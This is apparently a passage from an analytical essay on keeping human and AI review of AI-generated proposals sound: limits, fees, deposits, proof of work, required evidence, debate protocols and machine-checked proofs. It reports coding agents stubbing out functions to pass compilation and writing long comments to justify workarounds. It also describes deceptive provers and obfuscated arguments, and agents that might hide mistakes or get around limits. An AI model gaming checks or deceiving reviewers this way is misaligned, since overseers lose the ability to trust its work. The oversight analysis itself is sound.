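The score would also become less useful over time, as proposers learned to add work in ways it doesn't count. Naito simulates growing load and growing review capacity under 100,000 random combinations of assumptions. Combining the score with a limit on submissions delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review, for example by hiring. But if the score's effect wore off within about six years, the combination delayed overload longer than strengthening review alone in fewer than half the cases, no matter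 how strong the effect was at first. Naito thinks applicants with language models might make the effect wear off in only one or two years.

The limit on submissions performed better. If running it took nothing away from review, it never did worse than strengthening review alone, and it lasted longer in about 80% of cases where volume grew by 50% to 100% a year. These results depend on assumed growth rates, and the simulation leaves out the extra material that people would pack into each submission, so the real benefit could be smaller. Naito would add the score only where a limit had made submissions denser, and would withdraw it once it stopped working. The example company probably doesn't need the score, because it can measure and deduct the minutes its one engineer spends.

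### Large and urgent changes

A strict limit will sometimes hold up good work. A migration may have to change 300 files at once, and a security repair shouldn't have to wait until tomorrow because the agent used its sixteenth and last proposal of the day on a spelling correction.

Such cases need exceptions based on the type of proposal, not on how important the proposer claims it is. Naito would give priority to formal categories such as applications for urgent court orders. NIH exempts training grants and conference grants from its limit of six. The example company could give priority to fixes for security flaws that someone other than the agent has confirmed. If the agent could declare its own work urgent, it could easily get around the limit.

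The company could accept 14 ordinary pull requests a day and reserve two places for urgent ones. If three urgent repairs arrive on the same day, the third takes the place of an ordinary pull request, so the engineer still checks only 16. An urgent repair should go to the front of the queue but get the same check as everything else. On quiet days, she can use the spare time to review the agent's recent changes to sensitive files as a group.

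The engineer should agree to a large change before the agent writes it, so that the company can set aside time for the review. A 1,200-line change that nobody can sensibly divide will need more than three ordinary places, because she catches a smaller share of faults in large changes. She could review it over several days or share it with a second engineer, and the company could use seeded errors to test whether that restores her usual catch rate.

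Exceptions also need a limit. Naito suggests tying hardship waivers to a verified person and capping the number allowed in each period, and the same rule would suit large and urgent changes. If a quarter of the agent's work goes through as exceptions, either the ordinary limit is too low or someone has found a way around it.

Exceptions can't remove the main drawback of a limit, which is that it blocks useful work. If all 96 of the agent's daily pull requests are worth having, the company loses 80 of them every day under a limit of 16. The company can safely recover them only by adding reviewers or making each pull request quicker to check.

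## Charging proposers for the review they use

A limit of 16 pull requests a day gives an agent no reason to submit fewer than 16, even if most of them are junk. Charging for each pull request does give it a reason, provided that the agent or its operator has something to lose. Proposers can then decide which proposals are worth a reviewer's time. They often know more about that than the institution does before anyone has read the work.

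### When a worthless proposal is worth submitting

On average, a proposer gains from submitting a worthless proposal whenever

qB > c + f

where q is the chance that the proposal gets through, B is what the proposer gains if it does, c is the cost of making it and f is the fee. AI tools have reduced c to almost nothing, so without a fee even a small chance of success can be enough.

Suppose an open-source project pays $100 for each contribution it accepts, and an agent can write a worthless one for $1. When reviewers have enough time, they catch four in five worthless contributions, so each one earns the agent $20 on average. Any submission fee above $19 makes worthless contributions unprofitable, so the project charges $20.

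Then contributions quadruple. The reviewers can read only a quarter of them, and the project merges the rest unread. A worthless contribution now has an 80% chance of getting through, so it brings in $80 on average and makes a profit of $59 after the fee. The fee no longer deters worthless contributions when the project most needs it to. The profit attracts more of them, which lowers the coverage ratio further.

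| Coverage ratio | Chance of getting through if the project merges unread work | Fee that removes the profit | Chance if it closes unread work | Fee that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | $19 | 20% | $19 |
| 50% | 60% | $59 | 10% | $9 |
| 25% | 80% | $79 | 5% | $4 |

If the project closes unread contributions instead of merging them, overload makes junk less profitable, and a $20 fee is more than enough to deter it. But overload then hurts honest contributors too. Suppose a good contribution costs $10 to write and always passes a proper check. It earns $70 after the fee when reviewers read everything, but loses $5 on average when they read only a quarter of contributions, so honest people stop contributing. If the project refunds the fee for anything it doesn't read, the good contribution earns $10 on average, while the worthless one still loses $1.

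### A fee based on the cost to others

The fees in the table depend on B, which a project can't know for every proposer. It could instead charge for what each proposal costs everyone else. Part of that cost is the reviewer's time. The rest is the harm to other proposals, because a busier reviewer misses more of the faults in them. The fee is then

f = rL + HpVs

where r is the cost of a minute of review, L is the number of minutes the proposal needs, H is the cost of a missed fault, p is the chance that a proposal contains one, V is the number of other proposals that day and s is how much one more proposal lowers the share of faults the reviewer catches.

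The example company can estimate s from its seeded errors. The share the engineer caught fell from 82.5% to 80% when her load rose from 12 to 16 pull requests a day, and from 77.5% to 60% when it rose from 20 to 24. Suppose her time costs $1.50 a minute, a missed fault costs $2,000 and one pull request in twenty contains a fault.

| Load | Reviewer time | Harm to other proposals | Fee for each extra pull request |
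|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 12 to 16 a day | $33.00 | $7.50 | $40.50 |
| Rising from 20 to 24 a day | $30.00 | $87.50 | $117.50 |

A fee that covered only the engineer's time would be slightly lower on the busier day, because she spends less time on each pull request, but the full fee nearly triples. Naito compares such charges to a congestion charge, which drivers pay whether or not their journeys are legitimate.

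The company shouldn't rely on the fee alone. The fee has to be most accurate around the load at which the engineer starts to miss many more faults, but the company's measurements are least certain there. If it sets the fee a little too low, she may get 32 pull requests in a day. A limit of 16 prevents that even if the fee is wrong, so the company should keep the limit and use the fee to discourage junk within it.

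### Deposits that good proposers get back

A flat fee costs a careful proposer as much as a careless one. A review deposit charges only for proposals that waste the reviewer's time. If proposers forfeit a $50 deposit at each rejection, one whose work is accepted 80% of the time loses $10 per proposal on average, while one with a 5% acceptance rate loses $47.50. The institution doesn't have to know in advance which proposers are careful.

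Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed such a deposit for email. Before a stranger's message could reach a recipient, the stranger would have to put up an "attention bond" in an amount the recipient chose. After reading the message, the recipient could keep the money or release it. The expected cost to the sender is the size of the bond multiplied by the chance that the recipient keeps it. The bond makes use of what the sender already knows about the message. An old friend would expect to get the money back, while an advertiser who knew that most recipients would be annoyed would expect to lose it.

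Deposits, however, weaken faster than fees when reviewers are overloaded. In the earlier example, a proposer who puts down a $50 deposit on a worthless contribution loses $21 on average when reviewers have enough time. The $20 fee deters less, because the average loss is only $1. But when the project merges three-quarters of contributions unread, the proposer usually gets the deposit back and earns the $100, making $69 on average, compared with $59 under the fee. A project that uses deposits therefore has an extra reason not to merge unread work.

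Recipients who keep the deposits may also set them too high. Loder and colleagues consider a simple case in which recipients always keep the deposit. Suppose reading a message costs the recipient 20 cents more than it is worth to her on average, and senders' gains are spread evenly up to a maximum of $1. A 20-cent deposit is best for both sides together, because it makes senders pay for the harm they do. But the recipient would make the most money by charging 60 cents, which would halve the number of messages compared with a 20-cent deposit. A reviewer who kept forfeited deposits would have a similar reason to demand large ones, and to reject work that deserved approval. The money should therefore go somewhere that doesn't depend on her decisions, such as the project's general budget.

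Some experimental evidence suggests that charging works. Loder and colleagues cite a study of email stamps by Kraut and colleagues in which senders who had to pay sent fewer messages and chose them more carefully. Charges that varied with use reduced messages more than flat charges for access. Recipients didn't treat postage as a sign that a message was valuable. This is encouraging for review, because a reviewer who trusted proposals more when they were paid for would be easier to fool.

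Deposits seem well suited to the flood of security reports that software projects receive, but a strict deposit can punish useful work. According to *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), reports to Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and most were false. The article also describes five "confirmed" vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model reported in curl. After several hours of checking, curl's security team found one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. A rule that took $50 for every report that wasn't a vulnerability would have cost Anthropic $200 of its $250 deposit.

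A fairer rule would take the deposit only when the proposer could have avoided wasting the reviewer's time, for example by reading the documentation or running its own test. This rule takes more judgment to apply and leads to more disputes. Deposits also tie up money. A contributor with three proposals waiting needs $150, even if she expects to get most of it back, and some volunteers can't spare it.

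### Paying in computation

Dwork and Naor (1992), two computer scientists at IBM, made one of the first proposals to have senders spend computing time on each email, after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, they suggested that a sender's computer should have to solve a small puzzle for each message, which would take perhaps ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone writing to a friend would barely notice the delay, but at ten seconds each, a computer could send only 8,640 messages a day.

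The puzzle had to be moderately hard to solve, easy to check, and just as much work per puzzle when solved in bulk. One candidate was finding a square root in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Anyone can check the answer with a single multiplication, but finding it takes about a thousand for a prime of the suggested length. Each puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse an old solution. Dwork and Naor also let people exempt their regular correspondents, and let a central authority approve bulk mailings for a fee.

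This approach is now called proof of work. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. To make spam unprofitable even if its price returned to an earlier high, they estimated that each email's puzzle would have to take 43 seconds, limiting a computer to about 2,000 emails a day. That was about 33 times the 60 legitimate emails they estimated an average computer sent each day, not counting mailing lists. But spammers would buy faster machines, and even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times faster on some computers than on others, which reduced the margin to a factor of about 8.

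Spammers could also hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. If they controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. Each email would then need nearly six minutes of computing, and the margin would be only a factor of 4. Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. On a daily count, between 0.6% and 1.6% of honest customers exceeded the limits. On an hourly count, which matters for people who switch on a computer just before sending their mail, between 5% and 13% did.

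The arithmetic rests on rough estimates of spammers' prices and of how many machines they could hijack, but the margins would have to be hundreds of times wider for the scheme to work comfortably. CircleID, an internet-policy site, reports that Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable for email. Later proposals tried to reduce the work required of honest senders. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes giving puzzles only to senders whose messages look like spam. According to CircleID, Camp and Liu proposed adjusting the puzzle to the sender's reputation. Both ideas might help an open-source project, which could require puzzles from newcomers and exempt people with a good record, but like lower limits for new accounts, they won't stop a patient attacker.

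Proof of work suits AI proposers even less well. In the example, 96 pull requests a day overwhelm an engineer who can manage 16, though that is only six times her capacity. To match the cost of her time, the agent would also have to spend about $30 on computing for each pull request. Dwork and Naor regretted that solving their puzzles served no other purpose. It would be better for the agent to spend the $30 testing its own change.

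### Matching the reviewer's effort

Requiring proposers to do computation works better when the reviewer is also a computer. In LOCKSS, libraries preserve electronic journals by keeping many copies and comparing them. A library's computer asks others to calculate fingerprints of their copies, and if most of the answers differ from its own, it repairs its copy. Asking takes almost no computation, but answering means processing a whole year's run of a journal. In an earlier version of the system, about 50 hostile computers could use this imbalance to stop a network of 1,000 from checking and repairing their copies.

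*Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) describes how LOCKSS, a preservation system, defends against computers that abuse requests. At each stage, the requester has to prove that it has already done more computing than it is asking for, a method called effort balancing. LOCKSS also limits the number of requests and favours computers that have behaved well before. In simulations, attackers who abused these requests, however much computing power they had, did less damage than attackers who blocked the network connections.

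Effort balancing is only part of LOCKSS's defense. Giuli and colleagues point out that making an attacker do as much work as the defender matters only if the attacker's resources are limited. LOCKSS also limits how much work each computer accepts, which protects it even from attackers with more resources. A company that copied LOCKSS could make an agent pay for the AI monitor's computing, about $3 per review by Yang and colleagues' measurement, but it would still need to limit how much work the monitor accepts.

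Charging proposers also doesn't guarantee that anyone does the checking. Ethereum, a network whose computers run programs for its users, charges for each step of computation. In its original design, computers competed to add the next batch of results and collect the fees. The others were supposed to check the batch by repeating its calculations, but they weren't paid for this, and a computer that skipped it got a head start on the next batch. In 2015, Loi Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma and suggested limiting the checking each batch required, so that computers would gain little by skipping it.

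Human reviewers can face the same temptation. If a project pays $30 per review, a reviewer who takes 20 minutes earns $90 an hour, while one who approves everything after two minutes earns $900. If one proposal in eight contained a seeded error and a careful check caught four in five, the project would have to offer a bonus of about $2,700 per error caught before careful work paid as well as rushing. Paying by the hour is simpler, and the project can still use seeded errors to detect rushing.

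### What patent offices charge for

For years, patent offices have charged for features that make an application slower to examine. According to Naito, the European Patent Office charges for each claim after the 15th and each page after the 35th. The US patent office charges for claims beyond 20, for independent claims beyond three and for applications of more than 100 sheets.

When the European office raised its charges for extra claims in 2008, applicants responded by filing fewer claims. However, they kept the same breadth of protection by reducing the depth of their claims, and some patent practitioners recommend merging several claims into one that lists alternatives. It is unclear how much examining time the higher fee saved, since one claim with four alternatives may take nearly as long to check as four separate claims.

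The charges also tend to rise more slowly than the work. In Japan, a request for examination costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim, so an application with three claims costs 150,000 yen and one with fifty costs 338,000 yen, just over twice as much for nearly seventeen times as many claims. Such fees don't necessarily prevent a surge in filings. Japan received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. Applicants pay the examination fee separately from filing, so they may later decide that many of these applications aren't worth examining.

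A conference or journal could use a simpler rule that gives each author one free submission and imposes a rising charge for each further one. This spares people who submit occasionally, and nobody has to measure the length or difficulty of a paper. As with a per-person limit, though, a group can get around the rule by spreading its papers across its members.

### What an AI agent can pay with

An AI agent usually spends its operator's money, so a $20 fee affects the agent only if the operator reacts, for instance by changing its instructions or switching it off. A fee may be enough in an open-source project, where the operator decides how many copies to run. The example company would be paying the fee to itself, so it needs to charge the agent in something the agent can run out of.

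The most direct way to charge an agent is in reviewer time. The previous section gave the agent an allowance of 352 minutes a day, or 1,760 minutes a week. The company can also require a deposit. Suppose each pull request takes 22 minutes to review, and the agent must have another 22 minutes available as a deposit, which it loses if the engineer rejects the work. The table compares an agent that gets 80% of its pull requests accepted with one that gets 5% accepted.

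| One week's account | Accepted 80% of the time | Accepted 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Opening allowance | 1,760 minutes | 1,760 minutes |
| Pull requests submitted | 66 | 41 |
| Charged for review | 1,452 minutes | 902 minutes |
| Deposits lost | 286 minutes | 858 minutes |
| Left at the end | 22 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Pull requests accepted | 53 | 2 |

The deposit stops the worse agent at 41 pull requests instead of the 80 that either agent could otherwise submit, which saves the engineer 858 minutes of reviewing its bad work. The company should cancel any minutes left at the end of the week, because she can't save up her attention. An agent that carried over 1,000 unused minutes could overload her the following week without exceeding its allowance. The daily limit should stay in place for the same reason.

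This account works as a budget. The system that accepts pull requests refuses new ones when the balance is too low, so the limit holds even if the agent doesn't care about saving minutes. An agent that cares about getting its work merged also has a reason to submit its best work first. But the company should be careful about training the agent to use as few minutes as possible. The agent might learn to make its changes look simpler than they are, and such changes are worse than ones that take longer to review.

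The company could also charge the agent in computation. It could give the agent a fixed computing budget and deduct what AI reviewers use on each of its pull requests, leaving less for its next task. But an agent short of computation may test its work less. The deduction wouldn't constrain an agent that has found a way to use other people's machines, just as proof of work wouldn't have constrained spammers with hijacked computers.

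The company can also reduce the agent's autonomy. After a week of poor work, it might pause the agent, or restrict it to documentation and tests until its record improves. This may be the only penalty that matters to a system seeking freedom to pursue its own goals, although such a system would also have more reason to hide its mistakes. Some restrictions add to the review load. If the engineer has to spend three minutes approving a plan for each of 66 pull requests, the restriction takes up more than three hours of her week.

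### Proposers who can afford to pay

No reasonable fee will deter a proposer who stands to gain enough. If hidden access to a program is worth $100,000 to an attacker, and the attack has a 20% chance of getting past review, the fee would have to be close to $20,000 to deter them. In these cases the fee pays for the review, but reviewers still have to catch the attack.

Payment can make unwanted material look more respectable. When Yahoo and AOL planned in 2006 to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes, Van Alstyne said in BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* that this would probably reduce fraudulent email but increase unsolicited advertising from companies that could afford it. An attacker may also spend someone else's money. Lim (2008) warned in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers could make attention bonds unworkable. An outsider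 who took over a company's agent could likewise use up its deposits and reviewer minutes.

Naito responds to the problem of wealth by proposing that people should pay in time. He sets four requirements for any route that admits submissions beyond the normal limits:

1. It must not judge the content of a submission, because an automated judge can make mistakes and a human one uses up review time.
2. It must not use more reviewer time as more submissions come through it.
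3. The cost must be the time of a person whose identity has been verified, since money would let rich submitters buy as many places as they liked.
4. Each submission must carry its own cost, so that no single payment or certificate clears a whole batch.

Fees for extra claims or pages meet all of these except the third. To show that a system can meet all four, Naito describes one in which the submitter waits at an office that checks her identity at the start and the end, then gives her a passcode for one submission. The base wait might be two hours and would rise with the estimated review load, so a submission with eight times the threshold load would require sixteen hours. An AI system can write 100,000 drafts almost for free, but submitting them this way would require at least 200,000 hours of waiting.

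But companies could hire people to wait. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs a company $60, so 100,000 submissions would cost it $6 million, the same as with a $60 fee. The waiting would still be a practical obstacle, because it would occupy about 100 people full-time for a year. Naito accepts that people will hire others and argues that the volume then depends on how many they can find. Waiting also fails to deter someone with one very valuable submission. If success is worth $10,000 and time costs $30 an hour, the wait for a submission with twice the threshold load would have to exceed 330 hours to deter it.

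Naito doesn't recommend the waiting system and asks for something less burdensome that meets the same requirements. Waiting would be hardest on people with disabilities, people in remote places and people who can't take time off work. The third requirement is also the easiest to dispute. It makes sense for a patent office that has to treat a lone inventor and a large company fairly, but a company with its own agent can refuse the excess.

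### Small fixes and missing explanations

Charges can also drive away good work. Somebody who notices a spelling mistake in a program's instructions gains almost nothing from correcting it, though thousands of readers may benefit. B in the inequality is then close to zero, so even a $2 fee is too much. The proposers who remain are those with the most to gain, and their proposals aren't always the most useful to others. Loder and colleagues make a similar criticism of a flat tax on email, which can stop useful messages while letting harmful ones through.

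A free allowance solves much of this. An open-source project could let everyone submit a few proposals a month for free and charge only for more. It could also charge by review time, so a correction that takes two minutes to check would cost a tenth as much as a change that takes twenty. Naito would also give a credit to anyone whose submission took much less time to review than the institution had estimated.

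To save money, proposers may also leave out things the reviewer needs. Suppose a change has 100 lines of code and 30 lines of explanation, and takes 20 minutes to review. Without the explanation, it takes 35 minutes because the reviewer has to work out the purpose herself. At 30 cents a line, removing the explanation cuts the charge from $39 to $30. At $1.50 a minute, removing it raises the charge from $30 to $52.50. A project that charges by length should therefore exempt explanations and tests, or charge by the minute instead.

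Charging by the minute has its own weakness, because a harmful change that looks harmless gets a short review and a small bill. If the engineer approves a change in five minutes and it causes a fault the following month, the company can later charge the agent's account for the time spent finding and repairing it. It can't do that for faults nobody finds, so it still needs to spend some review time on changes that seemed easy.

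## Requiring proposals that are cheap to check

Limits and charges control how much work reaches a reviewer, but she still has to decide whether each proposal is right. She can save time by making the proposer supply evidence that takes far less effort to check than the work took to produce. She returns any proposal whose evidence is missing or can't be checked in the time allowed.

The engineer should look for the required evidence before she reads anything else. Suppose the example company's agent submits 24 padded pull requests that would each take 80 minutes to check. If she starts reading each one and gives up after 22 minutes, she spends 528 minutes, more than a full working day, and approves nothing. If she first takes two minutes per pull request to look for the evidence and finds none, she can return all 24 in 48 minutes.

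### Demonstrations of security flaws

GitHub has required evidence of this kind since May 2026. Each security report must include a working proof of concept, which is a demonstration, often a short program, that carries out the attack. A report that only describes what a flaw could lead to now counts as incomplete. Researchers must also reproduce anything an AI tool finds before submitting it. GitHub wants only a short summary, the steps to reproduce the flaw with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve.

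Requiring proposals that are quick to check moves work from the reviewer to the proposer. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to decide whether a described attack would work, but only ten minutes to run a demonstration. In eight hours she can check four descriptions or 48 demonstrations. An AI system can in seconds write a plausible description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but it can't produce a real attack that exploits it. The analyst still has to run the demonstration on an isolated machine and make sure it attacks the real product, not an altered copy.

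The rule didn't end the overload. In July, GitHub (2026) said its queue was still growing and announced further measures. Researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne may now send at most four reports while they establish one. GitHub also created an invitation-only programme that pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. It hasn't published how much time the proof-of-concept rule saved. The extra reports may be good ones, as they were at curl, so the growing queue doesn't mean the rule failed.

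Showing that a pull request is correct is harder than showing that a security flaw exists, which takes only one successful attack. Submitting a pull request implies that the change works in every situation that matters and does no harm in any of them, and no single run of the program can establish that.

### Two shortened pull requests

A reviewer can still ask a contributor to present a change in a form that is easier to judge. Lamb gives two examples from Apache DataFusion. One pull request added 1,526 lines, including long comments that obscured what the code did. Over several rounds, he asked the author to read the comments and explain them in their own words, which brought the pull request down to 1,164 lines. Another had more than 1,200 lines of code and tests that made a change in behaviour hard to verify. After several revisions, which included laying out tests for people to read,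 the project merged a 191-line version.

The first revision removed 24% of the added lines, and the second removed about 84%. Even after revision, the first pull request would be almost three times the example company's 400-line limit, while the second would fit easily. Lamb says the new version of the second also clearly showed how the program's behaviour had changed, an improvement that a line count doesn't measure.

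Lamb chose these cases to illustrate successes, so they don't show how often such requests work. The requests also took up his time. At the engineer's rate of up to 400 lines in 22 minutes, reading 362 fewer lines saves about 20 minutes, and several rounds of comments could easily take longer than that. The company can avoid spending most of this time by setting the required form in advance and having the agent revise its own work. For a change in behaviour, it might require a one-page record of what the program did with the same inputs before and after the change.

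### Tests for a million lines

Some changes are too large for anyone to read, however well the proposer presents them. Bun, a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript applications, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, its creator used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The work took 11 days and added 1,009,272 lines. The example company's engineer would need about 158 working days to read that much, even if she read 16 full-size pull requests of 400 lines a day.

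Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he checked it instead. Two AI reviewers examined each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. He checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the old and new code side by side. Most importantly, Bun already had a large set of automated tests written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the new version passed 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner says that nobody removed or skipped any tests, and that he confirmed they were running.

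This was good evidence that the new program behaved like the old one in the situations the tests covered, because the agents hadn't chosen the tests and the old program supplied the right answers. But the translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive, so the step ran only during development. In another, an agent had left in a temporary number that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but only a test that used an enormous project would have revealed the fault.

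After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also tested Bun's parsers, the parts that read files, on generated inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 more pull requests. The translated version is now widely used. Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of it in his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model. The count of 19 faults includes only those that people have found so far.

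The agents also showed how a proposer can pass a quick check without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours. A company could adopt the same rule, since an agent that has to argue at length for a shortcut usually hasn't solved the problem.

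Most projects won't have evidence this strong. Reviewers can check all of a translated program's behaviour against the old program, but a new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to decide what the right behaviour is.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

When tests can't settle a question, the proposer may offer an argument that the reviewer can check in parts. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to attack, and they repeat this until the disputed point is simple enough for the judge to decide. If this always worked, a reviewer could rely on an enormous argument after checking only one small part of it.

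In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a serious problem with this, after tests in which people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could often build what the paper called an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

The number 8,051 gives a small example. A standard test can show that a number isn't prime without finding what divides it. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that 8,051 is prime could offer two statements:

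- No number from 2 to 45 divides it.
- No number from 46 to 89 divides it.

If 8,051 isn't prime, a number in one of those ranges must divide it. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the statements is false, but can't say which without finding the divisor, 83. Anyone can try all 88 possible divisors of a four-digit number like this one. But Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has found. However many times the dishonest debater splits the ranges, the honest one can only guess which to attack.

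The team doesn't think this example would fool a judge, who could see that searching for factors is much harder than showing that the test is reliable. The arguments in their physics debates were more worrying. Dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments for every question the team studied, and these looked much like honest arguments, which were also long. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out.

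Checking a random sample of steps helps only if the argument has many flaws. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 steps and a reviewer has time to check 20.

| False steps | Chance that the reviewer finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 200 | 99% |

A reviewer who checks 20 steps of a long argument and finds no fault has good reason to trust it if overturning the conclusion would take 200 false steps, but she has learned almost nothing if a single one would be enough. Barnes and Christiano conclude that reviewers can rely only on arguments short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when they contain many. This applies even if the proposer is honest, because it can't point out a flaw it can't locate.

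### Prover-estimator debate

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the proposer write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a pull request, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would create far more reading for the reviewer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends a claim such as "this pull request is correct". The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

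1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses, and the reverse.
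5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judges a claim simple enough to check directly, and the prover's score depends on how far the estimator was from that judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In the older kind of debate, the critic must choose one to attack and is right one time in four. Over three such rounds, it chooses the false subclaim every time in only one case in 64. In the new debate, the estimator reports that exactly one subclaim is false and assigns each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 points three times in four and loses 0.75 points the rest of the time. Its average gain is therefore zero, even though the estimator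 hasn't found the flaw.

An honest prover that can answer all its subclaims and has a suitably robust argument is guaranteed to score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the number of times it divides the claim and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If a prover is right only a fraction c of the time, some estimator with moderately more computation can hold its average score to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the honest prover scores at least 0.0625, while one that is right 80% of the time scores at most 0.05 plus η. Training on these scores should therefore favour truthful answers.

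The robustness condition, called stability, requires that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can leave the conclusion with no support.

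Many security arguments belong to the second kind, since one faulty permission check can undo a hundred good ones. If the prover's only arguments are this fragile, the protocol rejects them even when they're correct, so it would turn away some good work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe error, because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable.

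The guarantee also has practical limits. It applies to average scores during training, so a reviewer can't use it to tell whether a particular pull request is correct. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one that needs the true answers, so it doesn't guarantee that training would find one. The original version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects. The work is theoretical, and its recommendations still need to be tested by training real models.

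A company can use the underlying idea without running the protocol. Its AI monitor could report how likely each part of a change is to contain a fault, and request more tests where that estimate is uncertain. The agent would then have to supply enough overlapping evidence that the case for the change doesn't depend on any single test. A monitor that can only name a fault or report that it found none can't flag code that is too confusing to judge.

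### Training models to show their work clearly

A company could also use models trained to produce work that is easy to check. The best-known experiment is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were correct. They trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the other for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and repeated the process.

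The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time got better at judging the solutions the model wrote in its helpful role. When the researchers instead trained a model only to reach correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they had before that training. But that model was also the most accurate, so training for clearer solutions meant giving up some accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. They tested one kind of problem, with known answers, and used models that are now old, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different for today's coding agents.

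They suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. The patch-shortening model by Luo and colleagues works similarly, and it doesn't reduce the number of problems solved. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Hammond and Adam-Day extended the approach to verifiers that can question one or more provers, and tested it on a task that involved checking code. A verifier that can ask questions doesn't depend entirely on what the prover chose to explain. But every question takes time, so the company would have to count the whole exchange against the review budget.

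### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the largest gap between the effort needed to produce work and the effort needed to check it. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on any understanding of why it works. A 10,000-line proof may have taken months to find, but if the check succeeds, the reviewer doesn't have to read any of it.

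The reviewer still has to read the theorem, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as stated. Suppose an agent proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that statement. The agent should also have proved that the output contains the same items as the input. A reviewer can spot this omission much more easily in a two-line statement than in the program, but no computer will detect it unless someone has specified what the program is for.

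OpenAI's recent releases show the difference such proofs make. In August 2026, it published ten results on long-standing open problems, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026). The proofs contained no instances of "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. Counting these is an easy way to detect gaps. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

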